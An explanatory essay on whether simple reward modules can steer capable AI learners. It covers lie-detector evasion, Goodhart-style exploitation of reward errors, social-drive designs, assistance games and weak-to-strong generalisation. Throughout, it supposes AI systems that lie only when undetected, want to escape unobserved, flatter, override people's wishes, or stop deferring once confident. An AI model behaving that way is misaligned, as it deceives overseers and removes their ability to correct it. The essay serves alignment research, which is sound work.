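Some payoffs from an experiment show how much depends on the learner. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained language models with a lie detector involved in labelling the training data. They assigned a value of +2 to an undetected lie, +1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie. If the detector catches a fraction p of lies and the learner can't tell which ones it will catch, the average value of a lie is

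2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Suppose a learner scores 1 for telling the truth, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected one. If the detector catches a lie with probability p, the expected score for lying is 2 − 3p, which is higher than the score for the truth only if p is below one third. Even a mediocre detector therefore makes indiscriminate lying score worse than honesty on average. But a learner that can predict the detector's misses can still gain by lying. Suppose there are 1,000 opportunities to lie, and the detector would catch 950 of the lies. An honest learner scores 1,000, and one that lies every time scores 100 − 950 = −850. One that can recognise the 50 safe opportunities, and lies only then, scores 950 + 100 = 1,050.

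In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, some models became honest and others learned to evade the detector. The outcome depended on how accurate the detector was, how much the model explored during training, and how strongly the training kept it close to an honest starting point. The main model was fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, but the experiment shows that models don't inevitably learn evasion when it is rewarded.

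Designers could also set honeypots, which are traps that look like safe chances to misbehave. Byrnes supports using them as a check, but he doesn't expect them to change what the AI wants. By analogy, a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts has learned which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave and will do so if a riot leaves the front door open. However, the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, whereas the dispute about AI is over whether training would create such a wish in the first place. Byrnes answers that the violations nobody caught would create it.

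Others hope that a learner will learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that learners already pick up exceptions that affect the reward. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

Probably the best objection came from a commenter on the essay, who argued that overseers only have to be good enough that the learner can't systematically exploit them. That is a high standard, but much lower than perfection. The commenter also complained that Byrnes gives the hostile AI perfect abilities while assuming that the AIs helping the supervisor are full of flaws. Byrnes rewrote part of the essay in response and now grants that AI assistants might keep a similarly capable learner from going very far in this direction. He still thinks the learner would want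 to escape if it were sure of not getting caught, though he doesn't claim that it ever would be sure.

The same discussion raised the point that training rewards what pays off within the period it measures, and a secret bid for power would rarely pay off before the end of a coding task. Byrnes doesn't think this limits an agent that plans the way people do. He gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan even though he couldn't have learned from experience to plan that far ahead.

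The arithmetic about undetected lies is hard to dispute, but the step from small unpunished violations to a desire for power is a conjecture about how the learner generalises. Byrnes applies it only to AIs that owe most of their competence to reinforcement learning. Behavioural tests can't easily settle the matter. The FAR.AI talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* points out that a model that is truthful only because it suspects a test can look the same as one that is truthful anyway.

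The argument also applies beyond simple modules. Another commenter asked whether it would equally defeat the rewards Byrnes prefers, which depend partly on what the AI is thinking, since a learner might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. Any detector with predictable misses has this problem, and a simple one probably just has more such misses.

### Searching for the module's errors

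A stronger planner considers more options, so it is more likely to find one that the module scores far too highly. How much this matters depends on what kinds of errors the module makes.

Let each option have a true value V, and let the module's score be V + X, where X is its error. Suppose that V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any score is then true value and half is error. The highest of n scores averages √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is about 1.54 for ten draws and 4.86 for a million. Halving gives the winner's expected true value:

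- best of 10: 1.54 × √2 / 2 ≈ 1.1
- best of 1,000,000: 4.86 × √2 / 2 ≈ 3.4

The module badly overrates the winner, since the error in its score also averages 3.4. But a wider search still finds better options, though less efficiently than it would with a perfect score.

Now suppose a module scores every option exactly, except that it mistakenly adds a large bonus to one option in a thousand, chosen at random. The bonus is always at least 10, and the chance that it exceeds a larger number s is (10/s)². So one bonus in a hundred exceeds 100, and one in ten thousand exceeds 1,000.

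| Options searched | Winner's expected true value, normal error | Winner's expected true value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0 |

In a search of a million options, about a thousand have a mistaken bonus. The largest bonus is typically in the hundreds, while true values differ by only a few points, so the winner is the option with the biggest mistake, and its true value is no better than average. In the upper rows, with up to a hundred options, the second module does better than the first. A designer who compared them using a weak learner would therefore choose the one that fails with a strong learner.

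Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They model optimisation as accepting only options that score at least t, and then raising t. Their theorem is that

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

so in the limit, selecting for the score does no more for true value than picking at random. It holds under four conditions:

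- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is "subexponential". For large x, two independent errors are about twice as likely to add up to more than x as a single error is to exceed x. In other words, a huge total nearly always comes from one freak error.
- Extreme values of V are much rarer than extreme values of X. Precisely, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p greater than 1.

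They also prove a converse. If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, the error is independent of V, and the probability of extreme errors falls fast enough, as it does for a normal distribution, then expected true value grows without limit.

Drake Thomas explains the difference intuitively in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). Under a normal distribution, extremes quickly become very rare. Among draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach 5. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a moderately high true value plus a moderately large error. With heavy tails, meaning that extremes stay fairly common, it most likely comes almost entirely from one of the two.

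Real reward models don't obviously have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only modest gains. But other researchers have measured over-optimisation in reward models, which shouldn't occur if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors aren't independent of it.

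A reviewer of Thomas's essay had already made this objection. Smiling faces are normally a good sign that people are happy, but not in a world full of artificial ones. The proxy fails there because the situation has changed, which has little to do with random noise.

Dependence can do damage even without heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, work out the case in which V and X are normal but correlated. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, then for a high threshold m

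E[V | V + X > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives half the threshold, as in the first example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which keeps the result positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the true value by a quarter of a point. Persuasion might work like this, since misleading the rater helps a bad proposal more than a good one.

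They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low true values. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls from 1 towards its minimum of 0, so strong optimisation is much worse than choosing at random.

Developers commonly limit over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting version. They measure the distance as KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each output. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time but, with probability c/t, produce an output that scores above t. This adds about c to its average score, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows, because under a heavy tail such outputs were not very rare in the starting version.

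A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that statisticians have understood this problem for decades, and proposed another remedy, in which the module subtracts a large margin, perhaps five standard deviations, from any reward it is unsure about. In the example with rare bonuses, the module can use a simpler fix and reject any score above 6, because true values that high almost never occur. A search of a million options then finds excellent ones again.

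That fix depends on knowing what a genuine success looks like. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers cap the reward, the agent has no reason to pay attention to huge gains or losses. Byrnes objects that penalising unfamiliar plans would also rule out the inventions that people want from AI. The commenter replies that the agent could investigate a strange plan cautiously before trying it. This seems sensible, but a module that tracks its own uncertainty and learns from evidence is no longer simple.

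The search argument doesn't apply to every simple module. The code that detects checkmate, for example, has no errors to find. The argument is strong when the module makes large errors that a search can reach, or errors that favour bad options. Designers often won't know whether their module makes such errors until a capable learner finds them.

### Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, seem to rule out control by a simple module altogether. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in 1956. Imagine a regulator that tries to keep some outcome steady while the world disturbs it. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the regulator's response stays the same, then

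number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

With 12 possible disturbances and 3 possible responses, the regulator can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than 4. To hold the outcome constant, it needs as many responses as there are disturbances.

A reward function with only two outputs, +1 and −1, can direct a learner in a complicated world. AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. The reward shapes the learner, which chooses the moves and so supplies the variety. Similarly, a thermostat dial may have only twenty settings, but the heating system it controls can handle all kinds of weather. Ashby didn't think his law ruled this out. The last chapter of his book is about how a person can select a machine that regulates more than the person could.

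The law is more relevant to selecting a goal. To single out one of a million possible goals, a module must send at least 20 yes-or-no signals, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Training easily provides that many. But the signals can distinguish two goals only if they differ between them, and "avoid lying" and "avoid getting caught" can receive identical signals however long training lasts.

The law also applies fairly directly if the learner is working against the module and the module has to block each trick separately instead of steering the learner. The tricks are then the disturbances, and a stronger learner has more of them.

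In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". The theorem shows that if a regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible without needless complexity, it always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees counts as a "model" in this sense. The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title, which, taken literally, would mean that a steering module needs a model of the learner it steers, perhaps one nearly as complex as the learner.

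Applied to a learner's goals, the theorem suggests that a module meant to correct them should respond differently to good and bad ones. A reward based only on visible behaviour can't do that while both kinds of goal produce the same behaviour. This is a fair point, but it restates the problem of undetected lies. Neither result gives a new reason to think that a small module can't steer a large learner.

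### When a learner would attack its own detector

People live for decades with crude detectors in their brainstems, and they rarely seem to use their far more capable cortices to fool those detectors. Your midbrain would probably mistake a toy spider on a string for a real one. A prankster might exploit that error, but real spiders don't, and you don't use it to trick yourself. Defenders of small modules can reasonably ask why an AI's learner would be different.

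Part of the answer is that most of the spider detector's inputs reach it for unrelated reasons, such as when you go into the shed to fetch a rake. In terms of the earlier example, nobody is choosing options by their spider score, so the chosen option is not especially likely to be one the detector has misjudged. You also have little to gain from the detector's errors, because a false alarm is unpleasant and a miss leaves you standing next to a spider.

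The brain's design also helps its simple reward circuits constrain a stronger learner. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain learns from a single signal, adjusting every connection to make bad experiences less likely. After a large spider runs at him on a camping trip, Ned becomes less keen on camping, which is fine. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Byrnes argues that real brains mostly avoid this because low-level perception learns by predicting what comes next instead of from reward, and the circuits that calculate rewards hardly learn at all.

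These protections are weaker for detectors whose output people enjoy. People don't seek out false alarms about spiders, but many seek sweetness without sugar, and pornography triggers sexual responses with no partner present. Here the cortex searches for inputs that set off an old detector, and whole industries help find them. People also work against their own alarms. Someone who is afraid of spiders but wants a job at a zoo may choose exposure therapy to deliberately change how their own brain reacts.

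An AI trained to increase a module's score is in the same position as the person looking for sweetness. A false positive raises the score as much as a real success does, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. If the same training signal also reaches the network that supplies the module's inputs, the AI is in Ned's position as well, because it can raise its score by perceiving the world wrongly. Designers can prevent that by training perception separately. Removing the incentive to search for false positives is harder, because the AI learns from the score. A more capable learner may also find ways to interfere with the module itself.

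## What encoding human-compatible motives would involve

The kind of learner Byrnes describes needs something in its reward function, and he sorts the possible drives into three kinds. The first are the few, such as curiosity, that the learner needs to become intelligent at all. The second are all the other drives in the human steering part, including hunger, disgust, fear of spiders, awe, and the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness. The third are drives that no animal has and programmers invent, such as a drive to raise a bank balance or design a better solar cell.

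Developers will include the drives their systems can't work without. They will probably also add invented ones, such as a reward for a rising bank balance. But a company can build an impressive product without social instincts, and nobody knows exactly how those instincts work. Byrnes therefore expects AI to lack them unless researchers figure them out and persuade developers to include them.

### Intelligence without conscience

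Byrnes argues that a learner, however intelligent, would not pick up social motives by itself. His main argument comes from high-functioning sociopaths, people who feel little guilt or concern for others. He says he has known a couple of them well, and that they understood science, mathematics, themselves and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. They could also work out what was honourable well enough to pass a quiz on it, but it didn't motivate them. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach empathy to psychopaths. The students got better at faking empathy, and one teacher concluded that the class had served as a "finishing school".

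Social drives also differ greatly among autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and mostly lacks negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence.

These cases show that a person can be very capable and understand morality without caring about it, which is the combination that worries Byrnes in an AI. They don't show that a mind could do without social drives entirely. Byrnes notes that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than toys, so they have some social instincts, and they grow up among people who have the usual ones.

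He thinks argument alone can't supply the missing motives. Suppose I tell you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. You ask why, and I reply that your ears have no pebbles in them and should. You will keep asking until I mention something you already care about. If a learner doesn't care at all about other people's welfare, an ethical argument has nothing to appeal to.

Researchers have proposed several ways to give it something.

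| Proposal | What designers must write | What the learner supplies | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy social instincts | Detectors for people and a rule that turns others' feelings into reward | Concepts of people and their feelings | It flatters people, or cares about the wrong beings |
| Build in care | A parental drive, or guardrails such as empathy | An idea of what helps people | It overrides people for their own good |
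| Make the learner unsure what people want | A range of possible preferences and a model of how behaviour reveals them | Observation and inference | It stops deferring once it feels sure |
| Select a learned concept as the goal | A way to find the concept and attach value to it | The concept | The concept misjudges unfamiliar plans |
| Infer drives from brains | A reward function fitted to brain data | Concepts, as in a person | Many reward functions fit the same data |

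### Copying the social instincts

You may feel a rush of pleasure when a friend tells you that someone you like finds you cute, but the steering part has no concept of that person or of being cute. Byrnes began puzzling over such cases in 2019 and proposed an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). The answer extends his explanation of the fear of spiders, in which a crude detector trains a predictor that then responds to the learned concept of a spider.

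The crude detectors here respond to signs of people, such as faces, voices, touch and the way people walk, and switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person". A predictor learns to switch on the same signal when you merely think of someone.

The steering part also needs a signal for how the other person feels. It already produces the signal for your own bad feelings, and another predictor learns which pattern in your cortex goes with that signal. This association seems redundant for tracking your own feelings, but it can help detect someone else's. Suppose you notice that Zoe looks upset. Byrnes proposes that the "thinking of a person" signal briefly turns your attention away from your own body. If the pattern for feeling bad is active at that moment, it's because of what you believe about Zoe, so the steering part can use the predictor's output as an estimate of how she feels.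 As with imagined spiders, the predictor must not learn during these moments, or the association would fade.

The last step turns the report into a reward. Byrnes draws this as a diagram, which a formula can roughly summarise:

reward = f × k × (the other person's apparent pleasure)

Here f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and k measures how much seems to be at stake in dealing with that person. Suppose your neighbour's displeasure counts as −3. With f = 1 and k = 1, you get a reward of −3, so you want to cheer them up. If your boss is equally upset, with f = 1 and k = 2, the reward is −6. If an enemy is equally upset, with f = −1 and k = 1, the reward is +3 and you enjoy it.

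Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want others to like them. It responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey", and at those moments that person is usually thinking about you. So a large share of the rewards come when someone is pleased or displeased with you in particular. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's rewards into four groups:

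| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about how the brain reads feelings, and much less sure about the final circuit, which he calls oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would separate friends from enemies. In an experiment he mentions, rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. That fits the theory, though he notes that a rat might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He suggests finding the cells that detect faces and testing each place they send signals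 to. A complete wiring map of a brain would also help.

In a rival account, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) describes two systems of empathy, one of which responds automatically to something like a wince, a scream or a needle entering flesh. She argues that people learn even this automatic response, for instance because adults mirror a baby's expressions. If so, engineers would find less to copy in the genome and would have to provide the right upbringing instead. Byrnes would probably answer that such an association can't survive unless something in the steering part protects it, because someone else's wince doesn't predict pain for the learner.

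#### Putting the circuit into an AI

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers how to build such drives into an AI. Detecting people looks easy, since existing software recognises faces and speech. Finding the AI's concepts of human feelings is harder. Designers could give the AI feelings of its own and copy the brain's method, or let it watch a lot of video and then search the trained network for the right concepts. Byrnes leans towards the second option. Sympathy could then develop from watching people on YouTube, but approval requires live people who react to the AI, as when a user says "great!" after it solves a problem.

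Sympathy by itself would be dangerous in a powerful agent, because it rewards the agent for other people's pleasure regardless of what they want. Byrnes imagines an AI strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. Sympathy can also lead an agent to ignore suffering. If a friend's pain makes you feel bad, you can relieve the feeling by helping, but also by looking away, deciding he deserves it, or persuading yourself he's fine. The detectors that trigger sympathy may also respond to the wrong things, so that an AI spends resources on the happiness of teddy bears.

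In people, the desire for approval counteracts some of this. Most of us wouldn't slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, partly because we take pride in respecting other people's wishes. But according to *Social drives 2* (2025), the desire for approval leads to flattery, grabbing credit, and hiding problems to avoid blame, as well as to helpfulness. An extremely powerful AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it.

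Byrnes spent a long time considering whether the good effects depend on the risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. An AI that could lie without risk would have no such scene to picture. But he noticed that he worries about lies the other person wouldn't mind, and that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing when he's sure he is right. He concluded that he takes pride in being honest, and that this sort of pride might survive even when nobody could catch the liar.

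It isn't obvious how to produce that pride. A person might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he already loved wine and came to admire people who share his taste. Byrnes thinks the first route would be a bad way to produce honesty. If an AI wants the approval of a man called Hugh, its rewarded actions have only Hugh's approval in common, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers the second route, in which an AI that hates confusion and loves understanding grows proud of finding out the truth and sharing it.

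He admits that this is a strange, roundabout way to get an honest machine. It is his favourite plan, but he writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", adding that the alternatives look worse. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he says he has "strong concerns" that an approval drive won't work in very capable AI, though he can't prove that it won't. Nobody knows how strong the drives should be, either. Very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else, so a useful range should lie in between.

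People sometimes turn out kind and honest, so this approach has some evidence behind it. However, they grow up slowly, in human bodies, among others of roughly equal power, and an AI with the same circuit would develop under none of these conditions.

### Building in care

At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton made the simpler-sounding proposal that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her baby. Rogelberg (2025) reports his reasoning in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. Hinton expects any smart agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he doesn't believe people can dominate such a system for long. He says a baby and its mother are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. According to The Decoder, he also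 thinks countries could cooperate on this research, since all of them want AI that supports people instead of replacing them.

The comparison with a baby and its mother supports the idea that a small module can direct a capable learner. A baby gets its mother to act by crying and by having a baby's face, and circuits in the mother's brain turn those signals into motives. Evolution, rather than the baby, built those circuits, and engineers would have to build the equivalent themselves.

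A baby's control is also limited. It gets food and protection, but its mother decides when it goes to bed and what it may put in its mouth. Adults living under an AI that treated them the same way might be safe but have little say over their lives. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that week that Hinton's framing was wrong, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

LeCun's two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. He described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own, but Hinton thinks submission will fail.

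Submission would address the problem of a carer who overrides people for their own good, but it can conflict with empathy. The planner in LeCun's design adds up penalties, so someone has to assign numbers to both guardrails. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would help her. If the empathy penalty for leaving her untreated is 6 and the submission penalty for overriding her is 5, a medical robot will treat her against her will. Raising the submission penalty to 50 prevents this, but the robot will then also obey a patient who asks for help in harming herself, unless the designers add another rule.

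LeCun also pointed out that parental instincts extend to other species. People and many other animals protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures, including some they would otherwise eat. This is encouraging if you want an AI to care about beings unlike itself, but people still eat most of those animals, and their concern depends heavily on how cute the animal is.

Byrnes doesn't think love needs separate treatment. He expects that the engineering behind it resembles the engineering behind sympathy and approval, so a solution for those would cover most of what matters. A parental drive would face the same difficulties as his circuit. It needs some way to identify the people it should care for, and it needs something to keep concern for their happiness from overriding their wishes. (Hinton expects most caring AIs to want to keep their maternal instinct, which is a question about whether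 steering lasts.)

### Making the learner unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would avoid writing down what people want. In his proposal, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. He and his colleagues formalise this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward function and only the person knows what it is. The machine begins with a range of possible preferences and updates it by Bayes' rule:

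P(preferences | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preferences) × P(preferences)

A machine like this can have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose an AI assistant could book a non-refundable trip for its owner. The trip is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −8 if she doesn't, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she does. If it books at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8

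If the assistant does nothing, the value is 0. If it tells her the plan and lets her switch it off, she will stop a bad trip and allow a good one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The assistant leaves the switch with her because her decision gives it information it lacks.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision one time in twenty.

| Chance that she wants the trip | Book at once | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 1 time in 20 |
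|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

With these numbers, the assistant stops asking once it is more than about 94% sure. It defers because it is uncertain, and a capable learner becomes less uncertain the longer it watches people. Its owner also looks less reliable by comparison, so the protection weakens as the capability gap grows. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, and Byrnes includes it among his doubts.

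Russell's side has a good answer as long as the machine's confidence is justified, because the machine in the last row then serves its owner better by acting, just as a self-driving car shouldn't stop on a motorway because a toddler presses the off switch. The danger is unjustified confidence. For example, the programmers might have allowed for only two possibilities, that the owner cares about price or that she cares about comfort, when she actually avoids flying because of the climate. The assistant sees her repeatedly choose slow, expensive trains and becomes nearly certain that she loves comfort, so it books her a first-class flight without asking. More evidence doesn't correct the mistake, because the programmers left her actual motive out of the possibilities it considers.

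For an assistance game, programmers have to specify a broad enough range of possible preferences and a model of how people's behaviour reflects them, including their mistakes. Byrnes adds that the code would have to identify which parts of a learned world model represent a person and her desires. He suspects that the learning methods compatible with assistance games would be much less powerful than brain-like ones. He also doubts that an AI that wants whatever one person wants right now would do much to protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs. He describes these views as tentative.

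### Selecting a goal from what the learner already knows

Designers can't point to a concept before the learner has it. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who used to build neural network models of the brain, therefore proposes letting the learner acquire concepts by whatever method works best, then pausing to choose one of them as its goal.

Herd compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. You could show it many examples of people helping each other, but it might think you meant something slightly different, such as charity with a hint of condescension. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and say "that!" If it knew some English, you could just use the word. Training by reward resembles giving examples, and Herd's approach resembles the other two methods.

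He identifies three plans of this sort. Byrnes once suggested getting a trained network to think about human flourishing, recording which neurons are active, and then directly setting the critic to assign that pattern a high value. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, would look inside a network for the process that searches for plans and change what it searches for. The third plan is for agents built on language models, where designers can state the goal in words.

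Herd argues that these methods remove the worry about rewards teaching the wrong goal, since rewards no longer create the goal. They also use the learner's best knowledge. A learner that predicts what it will see next gets detailed feedback on all its errors, while a reward is a single number, so prediction should produce richer concepts. But a commenter replied that training by reward may mostly select among concepts a model has already learned. If that's right, the two approaches are closer than Herd suggests.

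A concept can be good enough for understanding people and still be a poor goal. Suppose the critic scores plans by multiplying the activity of the "human flourishing" pattern by 10. A plan to build clinics activates the pattern at 0.7 and scores 7. A plan to put everyone permanently into a pleasant simulation activates it at 0.9 and scores 9, so the agent chooses the simulation. The learner formed its concept by predicting ordinary text and video, which didn't require it to rank such strange plans correctly, and a strong planner will find many of them.

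Herd accepts that the selected concept may fail in new circumstances and that its meaning can shift if the network keeps learning, so he prefers a modest goal such as "do what I mean, and check with me". In early 2024, he thought language models already understood an instruction to let a team shut them down for adjustments, although he wouldn't have trusted them with "human flourishing" in every situation. Models have improved a great deal since, which makes their understanding easier to rely on, but attaching the concept to the motives is still difficult. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes has ideas for installing a few simple or concrete targets but doesn't know how to install something like "what we would want if we knew more".

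### Inferring drives from brain data

Researchers might measure the human reward function instead of theorising about it. NeuroAI for AI Safety, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, includes a proposal to use data to infer the brain's reward functions and loss functions (measures of error that learning reduces). An AI trained with the inferred functions might develop motives more like ours.

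The difficulty is identifiability, which means that data can fit many different reward functions equally well. Behaviour alone leaves a lot open. Suppose a man on a diet chooses cake over salad 73% of the time. A common model of choice has

log(odds of choosing cake) = β × (reward of cake − reward of salad)

where β measures how consistently he chooses the more rewarding option. His choices make the left side equal to 1. He might be a fairly consistent chooser who likes cake a little more, with β = 1 and a difference of 1. He might be an erratic chooser who likes cake much more, with β = 0.1 and a difference of 10. The numbers also allow β = −1 and a difference of −1, in which case he prefers salad and usually makes a mistake. An AI built on the first interpretation would give him cake and one built on the last would take it away, and his choices can't show which is right.

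Recordings from the brain can help, but less than one might expect. Many dopamine neurons seem to signal how much better things are going than forecast, which in the earlier notation is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a friend greets you and this signal jumps by 5. Your brain may have an innate drive that rewards greetings, so that the reward r is 5. Or the greeting may bring no reward but raise V, your forecast of good things to come, by 5, because friends have often fed and helped you. Both explanations fit the recording, and for any V that researchers assume, they can find an r that reproduces every measurement. Which explanation is right matters because an AI with the innate drive would value company for itself, while one without it would lose interest in friends who stopped being useful.

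Researchers can narrow the possibilities with experiments. They can stimulate the cells they suspect of producing the reward, or study newborns, who haven't yet had time to learn how friends are useful. They can also trace the wiring of the steering part. Byrnes thinks scientists could map a whole mouse brain within years, but that even a complete map of a human brain would take an enormous amount of work to interpret.

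### Which drives to leave out, and whose to use

A perfect copy of the human reward function would include spite, which Byrnes would remove. This looks easy in his circuit, where designers could keep f positive for everyone so that the AI would never enjoy anyone's suffering. It could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. However, the circuit uses the AI's own feelings as a template for reading other people's, so an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. Byrnes suggests that the AI may need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, unless someone finds another way for it to learn what spite is.

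He would also rather not build an AI that craves status. But in his theory, status-seeking comes from the approval drive, which he wants to keep because it also produces helpfulness and pride in good conduct. Designers would therefore have to influence what the AI takes pride in, since they can't simply remove the status-seeking and keep the rest.

Designers would also have to decide whose feelings count. Byrnes is inclined to tune the detectors to people and let animals benefit indirectly, because people want them treated well. Anyone who thinks animals matter in their own right will object, and this classifier setting could affect a very large number of animals. Copying human drives doesn't settle the question, since people with ordinary social instincts have been indifferent to the suffering of slaves.

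Developers who give an AI an approval drive must also decide whom it should admire. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, and their parents can do little about it. AI developers would have far more control, because they could use a video classifier to determine whose approval triggers the reward. Byrnes would prefer an AI with a temperament something like his own, that of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He attributes this preference mostly to familiarity rather than narcissism, and developers familiar with other temperaments might choose differently. Designers of an assistance game must similarly decide whose preferences the machine should serve when people disagree, and anyone fitting rewards to brain data must first choose whose brains to record.

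## The view that a strong learner can generalise well from weak supervision

Herd proposes letting a learner acquire its concepts first and then choosing one of them as its goal. Ordinary training on imperfect labels may already do something similar. If a model can write complicated code, it probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts to use, rather than teach it what good code is. That might work even if many of the labels are wrong, so on this view the supervisor can be much weaker than the learner.

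Weak-to-strong generalisation happens when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. Researchers usually call the strong model the student.

### The original experiment

In 2023, no language model was far more capable than its human supervisors, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a weak model in place of the humans. The OpenAI researchers first trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and called its score the strong ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

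Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if all its labels had been correct scores 1. In a side experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of the test images right. A stronger vision model trained on AlexNet's labels got 64.2%, and with correct labels it got 74.9%. So the PGR is

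(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42

A smaller student reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.58. PGR measures how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the student's own ceiling the student closed, so the student with the higher PGR can easily be the worse classifier.

The main experiments covered three kinds of task:

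| Task | What the student predicts | Typical PGR | With larger students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers about ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Which of several chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

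Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, which was surprising because they were trained only to copy their supervisors. But the results were worst for reward modelling, which is the task closest to steering because a reward model acts as a steering module when developers use it to train a chatbot.

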